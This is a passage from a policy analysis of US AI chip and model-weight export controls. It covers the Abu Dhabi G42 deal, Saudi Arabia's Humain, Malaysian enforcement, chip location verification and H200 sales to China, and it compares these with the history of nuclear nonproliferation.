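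The rule had deliberate gaps. It exempted published models, and private models no more capable than the best published one. A Chinese company could therefore have narrowed the American control by publishing a strong model. The rule would also have let companies based in the United States or the listed allies show weights to foreign employees without a deemed export licence, probably because these companies depend on such staff. It put no new limits on using a model over the internet, so it would not have stopped distillation.

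The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights had little practical effect because BIS never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on remote access removed the special classification for weights.

American companies still may not supply blacklisted firms or help with weapons of mass destruction. But no export rule now specifically requires a licence for the most capable private models or sets security conditions for storing them abroad. This gap matters more as American companies put their models in foreign data centres to serve customers there. The companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their model weights, but they may spend too little on security because a theft would also harm people outside the company. The United States has also given up its only direct legal claim on a model that a Chinese company trains overseas, so it now has to act earlier,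 when someone supplies the chips.

### Why a copied model still needs chips

Someone who steals a model doesn't have to ship anything, but still needs computers to run it. The 200-gigabyte model with 100 billion parameters from the earlier example fits on one server with eight H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that server can serve a small team. This may be enough for a criminal group or a single laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in 2025 that anyone with the weights could more easily remove a model's safeguards.

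Running the model on a large scale would take thousands of chips. The model needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, or 2 × 10¹¹ in all. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if it achieves a fifth of that in practice, it produces about 1,000 tokens a second. Running 100,000 copies of the model continuously, each producing 50 tokens a second, would therefore take about 5,000 H100s. The 760 chips that a Chinese company can rent in one data centre without triggering the November rule could run about 15,000 copies. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the same chips could run more copies of them.

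BIS cited both training and running advanced models as reasons for the November rule. Chip controls can still limit how widely China uses a model after it has obtained a copy, but only to the extent that Chinese manufacturers cannot supply the chips themselves. Their ability to do so depends partly on the engineers they can hire and the lithography machines they can build.

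## Computing deals between governments

The Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia had private contracts with data centre operators, whereas France and the Soviet Union promised nuclear technology directly to other governments in the 1950s. The closest modern match is an agreement in which one government promises another a large supply of computing power. The most ambitious is between the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The United States imposed the ban itself, so it does not break the ban by supplying the Emirates. But the Emirates could later let Chinese companies use the American chips, or become a supplier to other countries.

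### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, presented a plan for a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the campus's capacity as 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build the campus and run it with American partners. Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers would have access to the computing power. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the agreement contained "strong security guarantees".

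Lennart Heim of RAND, quoted by The National (2025), calculated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. By TPP, that equals about 5.7 million H100s, or three times China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's median estimate. Most of the campus does not exist yet. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) gave a target of 200 megawatts for 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* later raised this to 500 megawatts and said the first Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026. At Heim's ratio of chips to power, 500 megawatts would support the equivalent of 570,000 H100s, not far below Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

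The campus would far exceed the AI Diffusion Rule's limit of about 50,000 H100s for countries like the Emirates. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a local company that passed strict security checks could have had up to 320,000 by the end of 2027.

The published terms of the new deal are short. In the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the two governments refer to "robust US security standards" and agree to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The published terms do not define the standards or name a penalty for breaking them. If a fuller agreement exists, outsiders cannot judge it.

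### G42's Chinese ties

G42 had worried American officials for years. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser, and some companies it invested in had ties to Chinese military and intelligence firms. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* draws on interviews that American researchers held in late 2024 with Emirati officials and executives of G42 and Microsoft. The Emirati embassy provided some help in arranging meetings. G42 told the researchers it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese companies in November 2023. It also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion, though one representative admitted that much of it had already lost value.

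G42 had a strong incentive to cut ties with Chinese technology firms. Microsoft agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in the company and needed American permission to send advanced chips to the Emirates. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Biden administration made cutting those ties a condition.

The removal of Huawei equipment, which Microsoft staff said they had watched, is better evidence of a break with China than the sale of the shares. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. Other Emirati companies kept their Chinese partners. The state telecoms company e&, for example, was working with Huawei on energy-efficient networks and data centres while it owned 40 per cent of Khazna, which builds Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE.

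One Emirati official told CSIS that decoupling from China was necessary in an "isolated part of our economy", while another called a complete break "anathema". China is the Emirates' largest trading partner. These facts are reasons to doubt G42, but there is no well-documented case of American AI chips passing through the company to China.

### The July 2026 rule

The first large approval for G42 came in November 2025. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), each company's full allotment equals about 130,000 H100s. The department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish.

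On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the need for a licence for the main Emirati buyers. Under the rule, which appears in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, three groups can receive advanced chips in the Emirates without one:

- government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries

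Other companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence or a place on the approved list. The commerce secretary decides on additions to the list within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required the Defense and Energy departments to approve comparable buyers as well.

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites a reported Emirati promise that American investors would own most of G42. *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (Al Bayan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. Such a sale would not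 necessarily give them a majority.

BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state investment firm, but gave no reason. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule. The connection gives critics a reason to ask who in Washington wanted the rule and why, but it does not prove that anyone traded favours.

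Leber and colleagues objected in August that the July rule had ended American limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres, because BIS had set those limits through licences. The November rule on rentals closed part of this gap. Under the July rule, approved buyers must still obey the end-use controls in part 744 of the export regulations, which include the November rule. Anyone sending chips to G42 therefore needs a licence if they know that the data centre will rent computing power above the November rule's threshold to a Chinese company. But the November rule did not restore the security and reporting conditions in the earlier licences.

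### Saudi Arabia's arrangement

Saudi Arabia received the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025 but has since had less freedom to buy them than G42. It remains in Country Group D:4, a list based on concerns about missile technology. BIS removed the Emirates from that list in July. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restores the licence requirement for the whole group, so American officials can attach conditions to each Saudi purchase.

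Humain is also more plainly a state company. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set it up, and the state oil company Aramco has bought 49 per cent of it for $2.6 billion (Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026)). In October 2026 Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, of which an unnamed American customer will take 50 (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). At the Middle East Institute's ratio of about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, 84 megawatts is about 42,000 chips, with 17,000 left for other customers. Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same terms as the Emirates.

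### What China has supplied

Chinese companies have offered the Gulf states an alternative, but the known offers are small. A Microsoft representative told CSIS that Huawei was exploiting slow American approvals "to the extreme" to win back Emirati officials. Microsoft competes with Huawei, so it had an interest in making the threat sound urgent. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that controls on chipmaking tools limit the number and quality of chips Chinese firms can produce. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China.

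Bloomberg reported the following month that Huawei had offered an older processor, the Ascend 910B, to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand in quantities in the low thousands, but had not closed a deal. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei processors by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. BIS had just warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, which may have deterred buyers. There is no reliable public count of the Chinese AI chips that have reached other countries.

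China has a longer record of building ordinary data centres abroad. In 2021 Senegal opened one built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, and its president ordered ministries to move their data there. These centres give a Chinese company influence over a government's computer systems. But they mainly store records and run office software, so the number of Chinese-built data centres is a poor guide to how much AI computing China has exported.

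Public evidence is thinnest for Russia, Iran and North Korea. President Vladimir Putin told his government and the state bank Sberbank around the start of 2025 to work with China on AI, and Sberbank then announced plans for joint research between scientists rather than a supply of chips. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which is partly state-owned, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American equipment to Iran, and the Washington Post reported in 2019 that Huawei had secretly helped to build North Korea's mobile network. Both cases concerned telecoms networks. No public evidence shows the Chinese government supplying any of the three countries with large amounts of AI computing, but it could be doing so secretly, since remote access to a data centre in China would leave no customs record.

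### Whether to spread chips or withhold them

Supporters of the Gulf deals point to the shortage of electricity and construction capacity in the United States. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, so the United States must build with partners that have energy and money. Those partners would work under American security rules, and their systems would depend on American suppliers. This dependence has begun in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials there use OpenAI's models, running on chips inside the country, to check applications against government rules. The more work a government moves onto such a system, the harder it would be to switch to Huawei.

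Refusing a deal can also lead a country to seek alternatives. CSIS warned in 2025 that countries facing American caps would not simply accept them, and might slowly build their own systems together and rely on openly published models, many of them Chinese. Israel's and Brazil's turn to European nuclear suppliers supports the general point. The American Security Project goes further, saying that broad export controls had already caused the United States to lose influence over AI in the Middle East to China. That is more plausible for surveillance and telecoms equipment than for AI chips, because Huawei has had few AI chips to sell.

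The best argument against the July rule is that the United States could have asked for a lot in return, because the same shortage of Chinese chips left the Emirates unable to get comparable chips elsewhere. Leber and colleagues found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. They also think protecting model weights in the Gulf will be harder now that American officials have less legal authority there.

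Dependence on American technology may not last, either. Chips keep working for years after delivery, so a supplier can threaten only to withhold the next ones. Microsoft executives told CSIS that they could "lock" the Emirates into American technology, but CSIS's researchers doubted this because large AI companies have the engineers to switch. G42 already buys from several American chipmakers and wants its customers not to notice which chips they are using. Emirati officials said they had sided with the United States mainly because its technology was better, so they would have less reason to stay if China catches up.

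G42 is also becoming a supplier. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) describes G42's agreement to install a supercomputer in India with chips from the American company Cerebras. Licence-free access covers only the Emirates, so this machine falls under the rules for India. But each such project puts another company and another government between the United States and the final user.

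Kroenig's theory of nuclear assistance would not predict the Emirati deal, because the United States can easily project military power in the Gulf. Gheorghe's argument about competing sellers fits better. American officials loosened their terms partly because they feared losing a customer to Huawei, although Huawei had little to offer.

The evidence favours attaching conditions when supplying partners. The Emirates' clearest concession, the removal of Huawei equipment from G42's data centres, came while the company was waiting for American licences. No comparable concession is known to have followed the July rule. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the rule will make AI more secure (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*), but his company benefits directly from it.

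### The terms that matter

| Term | Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | G42, which is due to become American by April 2027 | Humain, a state company |
| Operator | American companies under the 2025 plan, but G42 can now receive chips itself | Humain, partly for an American customer |
| Customer checks | Promised in 2025, details unpublished | Details unpublished |
| Inspection | A voluntary tracking system run by G42, and US export control officers | Reports to the US government, details unpublished |
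| Breach | No published penalty specific to the deal | None published, but officials can refuse the next licence |

American ownership would make G42 easier to investigate and sue in the United States. It would matter less in a dispute between the two governments, because the Emirates would still control the land, the electricity supply and the police. Who operates the chips probably matters more from day to day, since the operator can see who is using them and can cut a customer off. Lutnick said in 2025 that American companies would operate the chips, but the July rule does not require this for chips sent to G42 or to Emirati ministries.

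Customer checks cost money, and a G42 executive complained to CSIS that compliance was driving customers to competitors with looser rules. G42 accepted this while its licences depended on the checks, but it now has less reason to keep doing them.

G42 has gone further than most operators in allowing inspection. The UAE Embassy says the company is testing a system that uses cryptography to track every workload on its American chips and lets US officials see the results in real time. If it works, officials could spot a barred customer without visiting the building. But the system is a voluntary pilot, and G42 could presumably end it. It also cannot track chips that are not connected to it, including any the armed forces buy. American officials would still need to inspect sites and count chips, and CEPA describes the agency responsible as understaffed and poorly equipped.

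The largest gap in the published Emirati framework is that it gives the United States no right to demand the return of what it supplied after a breach, whereas American nuclear agreements do. BIS could still blacklist G42 or remove it from the approved list, but that would only stop future deliveries and would cause a public quarrel with a military partner. It would be easier to act when the approval expires in April 2027. If G42 has to apply again, BIS can require the tracking system and American operators as conditions of renewal.

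## Which controls have worked, and which could work for chips

Governments have much more experience controlling bomb material than AI chips, and differences between the two make some controls easier for chips and others harder.

| | Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | About 15 states can enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Nvidia designs most of those on open sale, and TSMC makes them |
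| Quantity needed | 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium | Hundreds to run a model for many users, tens of thousands to train a leading one |
| Civilian demand | Small, because most reactors use low-enriched uranium | Millions of chips a year |
| Useful life | Thousands of years | Roughly three to six years |
| Ease of detection | Gives off radiation and leaves traces on surfaces | A single server looks like any other, but a large data centre uses a lot of power |
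| Remote use | None | Possible over any fast network |
| Existing inspection | IAEA inspectors in almost every country without the bomb | No international inspectors, but American officers visit some buyers |

The IAEA assumes a state could make one bomb from these quantities of uranium or plutonium, so losing track of 25 kilograms can be a complete failure. AI has no such threshold, so a control that stops only some chips is still useful. On Epoch AI's median estimate, stopping half of all smuggling would have left China with about 18 per cent less AI computing power at the end of 2025.

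Chip supply is also more concentrated. Israel and Brazil avoided American nuclear conditions by buying from Europe, but a company that cannot get Nvidia's chips has few comparable sellers to turn to. Chips go out of date, too. If China did give Pakistan enriched uranium in 1982, the uranium would still be usable, whereas a company with smuggled chips from 2023 already wants newer ones. A state that fails to control one generation of chips can therefore partly recover by enforcing the rules better on the next.

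Nuclear experience is less helpful on civilian demand and remote use. Governments can refuse nearly every request for highly enriched uranium, but they have to allow most chip sales and identify the few they should block. Nobody can use plutonium over a network, so the closest precedent for controlling rented chips is the user log that the United States required for India's Cray supercomputer.

### Pressure on suppliers and buyers

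In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) explains why the United States stopped the South Korean sale quickly but took longer to stop the Pakistani one.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, had started a secret weapons programme in December 1974. He doubted American protection because the United States had announced in 1970 that it would cut its troops in the country from 63,000 to 42,000. American officials now threatened to withdraw the rest and to end their help with civil nuclear power. South Korea needed the troops to deter North Korea, and the United States was its largest trading partner. South Korea joined the NPT in April 1975 and gave up the French plant that December. American diplomats persuaded France to accept the cancellation.

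Pakistan had less to lose. The United States had stopped selling it arms during its 1965 war with India and refused it a security guarantee after India's nuclear test in 1974. In August 1976 President Gerald Ford's government offered Pakistan 100 A-7 attack aircraft if it gave up the plant. The secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, was willing to withhold the aircraft but not all military aid. "Non-proliferation is not our only objective in South Asia," he had said in July. Pakistan turned down the offer.

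France kept to its contract for two more years, then proposed changing the plant to produce a mixed fuel that would be harder to use in a bomb. Pakistan refused, and France cancelled the sale in 1978. American intelligence expected the cancellation to sharply reduce the odds of a Pakistani bomb. The pressure on France had closed one route to a bomb, but Pakistan still wanted the weapon, and Abdul Qadeer Khan was already working on uranium enrichment.

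A supplier can be harder to pressure when it is a close ally. Ford and Kissinger met the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, three times in 1975 without raising his country's nuclear sale to Brazil. Cleary argues that they did not want to endanger a relationship they needed for the defence of Europe.

The best parallel for chips is American pressure on the Netherlands over ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Dutch government has not let the company ship one to China since the United States raised the matter in 2018 and 2019. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some of their less advanced machines. The American pressure on the Netherlands has worked better than the pressure on France over Pakistan, mainly because China had no other seller. But in 2023 Huawei released a phone whose main processor SMIC had made with older machines, though many people had thought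 that chips with such fine features would need extreme ultraviolet ones.

### American sanctions on Pakistan

The United States also tried to punish Pakistan directly. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without accepting full safeguards, and President Jimmy Carter's government applied it to Pakistan in 1979. Within weeks of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter offered Pakistan $400 million in military and economic aid to secure its help against the Soviet army. Pakistan's ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, rejected this as too little. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan's government agreed on $3.2 billion over six years, and Congress allowed an exception to the amendment.

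Pakistan used those years to build its enrichment plant and obtain a weapon. The sanctions might not have stopped it even if the United States had kept them, since Pakistan had started its programme after losing a war and half its population in 1971. But the exception removed most of the penalty for continuing. Other governments also watched such decisions. Cleary writes that Park and his advisers had hoped the United States would eventually accept a South Korean bomb, as it seemed to have accepted Israel's.

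Congress tried to make some penalties automatic. Highsmith explains that a president can waive most American nuclear sanctions by finding that they would harm national security or non-proliferation. The Glenn Amendment, which ends most aid, arms sales and government credit to a country that tests a bomb, has no such waiver. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, and the sanctions took effect at once. By July Congress had exempted purchases of American wheat, of which Pakistan was a major buyer. That October it let the president waive many of the other penalties for a year. President George W. Bush lifted the rest in September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

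The penalties in the November 2026 chip rule for countries that tolerate evasion are all discretionary. This lets the United States treat a careless government differently from a hostile one. It also lets a government with something valuable to offer avoid penalties by bargaining, as Pakistan did.

### Malaysia's controls and what they cost

Host governments can enforce controls in places American officers cannot reach, as Austria and Sweden did with import certificates during the Cold War. Malaysia began to build such controls in July 2025, when it started requiring a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. Teoh reports that companies still need no licence to bring the chips in, and data centres don't have to tell the government who their users are. The industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia's rules on customers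 are stricter than Malaysia's. It requires its cloud partners to provide some information about customers and to keep Chinese business below half of their services.

The permit applies at the border, so it could catch a server bound for China but has no effect on a rental. It also left officials with little power to investigate companies inside the country. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declined to investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes him as saying that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought its chips for its own data centres.

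The same day, Johari proposed a law that would require anyone planning a data centre to disclose its operator, its location and the number of processors it will import. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, officials would compare the declared chips with the site's electricity use, and a site that used too little for the number declared would come under suspicion. The article notes that chips' power draw varies in practice and that the plan lacks physical audits.

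Electricity records could reveal an almost empty building, but to catch smaller losses, inspectors would have to go inside and count the chips. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 10,000 H100s need up to 12.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the operator secretly sold a fifth of them, the maximum would fall to 10.2 megawatts. A site that still had all its chips but ran them at four-fifths of full power would show the same reading.

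The proposed law would help more if it also covered customers. The government cannot tell from a list of processors whether a Chinese company is renting them, which is what the November rule depends on. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia asked the United States to explain how the rule treats services to third parties. Johari had already told operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's investment agency told data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. That went further than the American listing, which restricts what others may supply to the companies.

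Malaysia has a lot at stake. Approved investment in data centres totalled 385.7 billion ringgit (about $92 billion) between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Half of new financing deals had stalled, and bankers expected them to wait up to six months for clarity from Washington. YTL Power, whose data centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in a week as investors tried to work out how much it depended on Megaspeed. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a property consultant who says that investors have become more selective but have not left. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built.

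The November chip rule is not the only cause of the slowdown. That month President Donald Trump also announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad, which Kenanga, a Malaysian research house, estimates could affect about 10 per cent of Malaysia's planned capacity. Investment approvals had also slowed before either announcement. They totalled 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of 2026, an average of about 48 billion a quarter, and 123.5 billion in the first nine months, which leaves 27.7 billion for the third quarter. Approvals vary a lot from quarter to quarter, so this drop may mean little.

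The freeze gave Malaysia a strong reason to cooperate, since banks would not lend until the government and its data centres had satisfied Washington. Keeping that cooperation may be harder. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, but China invested about 38 billion. If lawful projects cannot get chips even after Malaysia tightens its rules, its government will gain less from enforcing them.

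Host governments also need information. Singapore said in November that it had received little information or help from the United States during its 2025 inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that neither country had made a formal request to his government. American officials may have withheld information to protect a criminal case, but it is hard to judge whether a government tolerates smuggling if nobody has told it who is suspected.

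### Inspectors and how many are needed

Most NPT members without nuclear weapons have accepted the Additional Protocol as well as the safeguards the treaty requires. Under the protocol, they report more and let IAEA inspectors visit more places, so the IAEA can look for undeclared work as well as count what a state has declared. The agency covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

BIS has no comparable rights. Its officers need the host government's consent for end-use checks, in which they visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be. They make more than a thousand of these checks a year. In early 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and only one covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The agency's whole budget, for every kind of dual-use export, was about $190 million. The government asked Congress to raise it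 by more than half for 2026.

BIS has found a way to pressure governments that refuse consent to its checks. In October 2022 it announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the company concerned would go on a list of unverified buyers, and after another 60 days the company could go on the trade blacklist. China had often delayed checks, but its commerce ministry soon began to allow more of them. By December BIS had taken about two dozen Chinese companies off the unverified list after successful visits. It blacklisted nine Russian companies it had been unable to check. The threat worked on China because Chinese companies wanted to keep buying American goods, while Russia was already under an embargo.

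Officers making more visits would also need to test the equipment, because some of it could be replicas, as was allegedly true in the Super Micro case. They could choose servers at random and have each one run a calculation that only a working chip could finish in time. If a fraction *f* of the servers are fakes, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*. With 5 per cent fakes and a sample of 60, the chance is about 95 per cent. That chance is nearly the same whether a site has 1,000 servers or 10,000, so even very large data centres would not need large teams.

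The number of sites is manageable too. Malaysia has 117 data centres, less than a tenth of the number of places the IAEA covers, and many of them probably have few AI chips. Small dealers are harder to inspect, because 50 servers can fit in an ordinary warehouse. But Epoch AI's list of alleged cases suggests that most smuggled chips passed through a few big buyers, so inspectors would do the most good by visiting big buyers.

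An inspection regime also needs someone willing to act on what it finds. Kissinger raised this problem in the 1970s, when the United States suggested that Iran reprocess nuclear fuel in a plant shared with foreign partners. He privately called the idea a "fraud". He worried that if Iran threw the foreigners out, their government might not protest for fear of harming its other interests. Washington could be similarly reluctant to protest if Abu Dhabi expelled the American companies that run data centres there.

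### Checking where a chip is

Nuclear inspectors leave seals and cameras in place so they don't have to be present all the time. A government can remove this equipment, but other countries will then know something is wrong. In December 2002, North Korea cut the seals and disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon reactor and expelled the inspectors. The equipment could not stop North Korea from making plutonium, but it made clear when the country broke the arrangement.

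Location verification could do something similar for chips. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, described one method in 2024. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs the number with a secret key stored on the chip and sends it back. The server measures how long the round trip takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

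If the server is in Singapore, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, or on the Chinese mainland. A data centre in Johor, just across the strait, should easily meet the limit. A smuggler can make a reply slower but not faster, so they could not make a chip in China appear to be in Johor unless someone had extracted its key.

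In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make such checks compulsory. Within six months of the bill becoming law, companies could export advanced chips only with a way to verify their location. They would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House of Representatives. In July the White House's AI plan recommended exploring location checks, but Congress ended the year without passing the bill.

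Nvidia has shown that verifying a chip's location is technically feasible. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built software that can estimate where a chip is from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Installation is optional and a smuggler would not install it, so the software in this form mostly helps honest operators prove that they still have their chips. American officials have also hidden ordinary tracking devices in some server shipments, according to an earlier Reuters report. These devices can show where a shipment went, but only if officials already suspect it and the smuggler doesn't find the device.

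Nvidia opposes compulsory controls built into its chips. Its security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a "kill switch" or secret means of access would be a gift to hackers. This is a strong objection to a feature that can shut a chip down remotely, but a weaker one to a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a number. The risk of losing sales is a more serious objection. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and security risks in its H20 chip, citing the American proposals. Buyers elsewhere might also prefer a supplier that cannot locate their equipment.

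A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet cannot respond to a location check, and some honest buyers, such as banks and armies, keep their computers offline. Officials would have to treat a missing response as a reason to visit, not as proof of smuggling. Older chips without a suitable key could not be checked. Location checks would make smuggling harder but would not help with rentals, because a chip in Johor will pass whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. For rentals, officials would still need the operator's records.

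### Selling the H200 to China

The United States began to consider allowing sales of some advanced chips to China while it was pressing other countries to withhold them. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, and the January 2026 rule set the terms. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below the first limit, while Nvidia's newer B200 is far above it.

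An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government can charge a 25 per cent tariff on them. The application must also list any remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other places.

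The rule caps sales to China at half of sales to Americans, but that still allows a lot of computing power. If Americans had received a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, equal to three-quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, and its staff would have to judge the buyers' promises about remote users.

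It also left an odd difference based on location. BIS will consider a sale of H200s from the United States to a company in Shanghai, but the January rule kept the presumption that BIS would refuse sales of the same chips to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia, as well as re-exports to China from a third country. This has some logic, because only direct exports pass through the American laboratory and count towards the limit. But a Malaysian official could reasonably ask why a Chinese company is treated as a greater risk in Malaysia than in China.

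Supporters of the sales can answer that legal sales are better than smuggling, because officials know who has the chips and American companies get the money. Legal supply should also reduce the premium that makes smuggling profitable. These advantages are real but depend on BIS being able to check what happens to the chips inside China, where its officers need permission from China's commerce ministry to visit anyone.

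The comparison with Pakistan is imperfect, because Reagan's government stopped pressing Pakistan over the bomb in return for help in a war, whereas the H200 decision brings in revenue and may keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. But in both cases the United States weakened its own control when it wanted something else, which makes it harder to persuade other governments to accept losses for the same control. The Netherlands and Japan have given up sales of chipmaking machines, and Malaysian data centres may lose half their customers.

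### States outside an AI agreement

The controls so far are American rules that other countries tolerate. Several researchers have proposed international agreements on advanced AI instead, and each agreement would need a way to handle states that refuse to join.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify whether each country enforces agreed standards for civilian AI. Members would refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries or import goods made there with AI. This gives a government two reasons to join, and it puts the burden on states instead of individual companies. The proposal resembles the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the agreement. Every UN member eventually joined. But affordable substitutes for those chemicals soon appeared, so countries lost little by joining,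 while a country that gave up leading AI might lose much more.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on AI more capable than humans, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and moves large groups of chips into monitored sites. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. If any state, member or not, pursued a dangerous project, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

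Both proposals depend heavily on which countries stay outside. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were members, a small country outside could not replace its chips and would fall behind within a few years. China could continue with its own chips, and its companies could supply other outsiders, as Pakistan supplied Iran and Libya from outside the NPT. Using force against a nuclear-armed state would also be so dangerous that the threat might not be believable.

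An agreement would need to cover member countries' companies as well as their territory. Otherwise, a firm could rent chips in a non-member country and do work there that is banned at home, much as the German army did at Lipetsk. Article III of the NPT covers nuclear activities under a state's control anywhere, and an AI agreement could apply the same principle to training runs.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

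Critics argue that export controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the chip controls a failure and said they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop faster. Nvidia wants to sell to China, but the argument has a precedent in India's PARAM computer.

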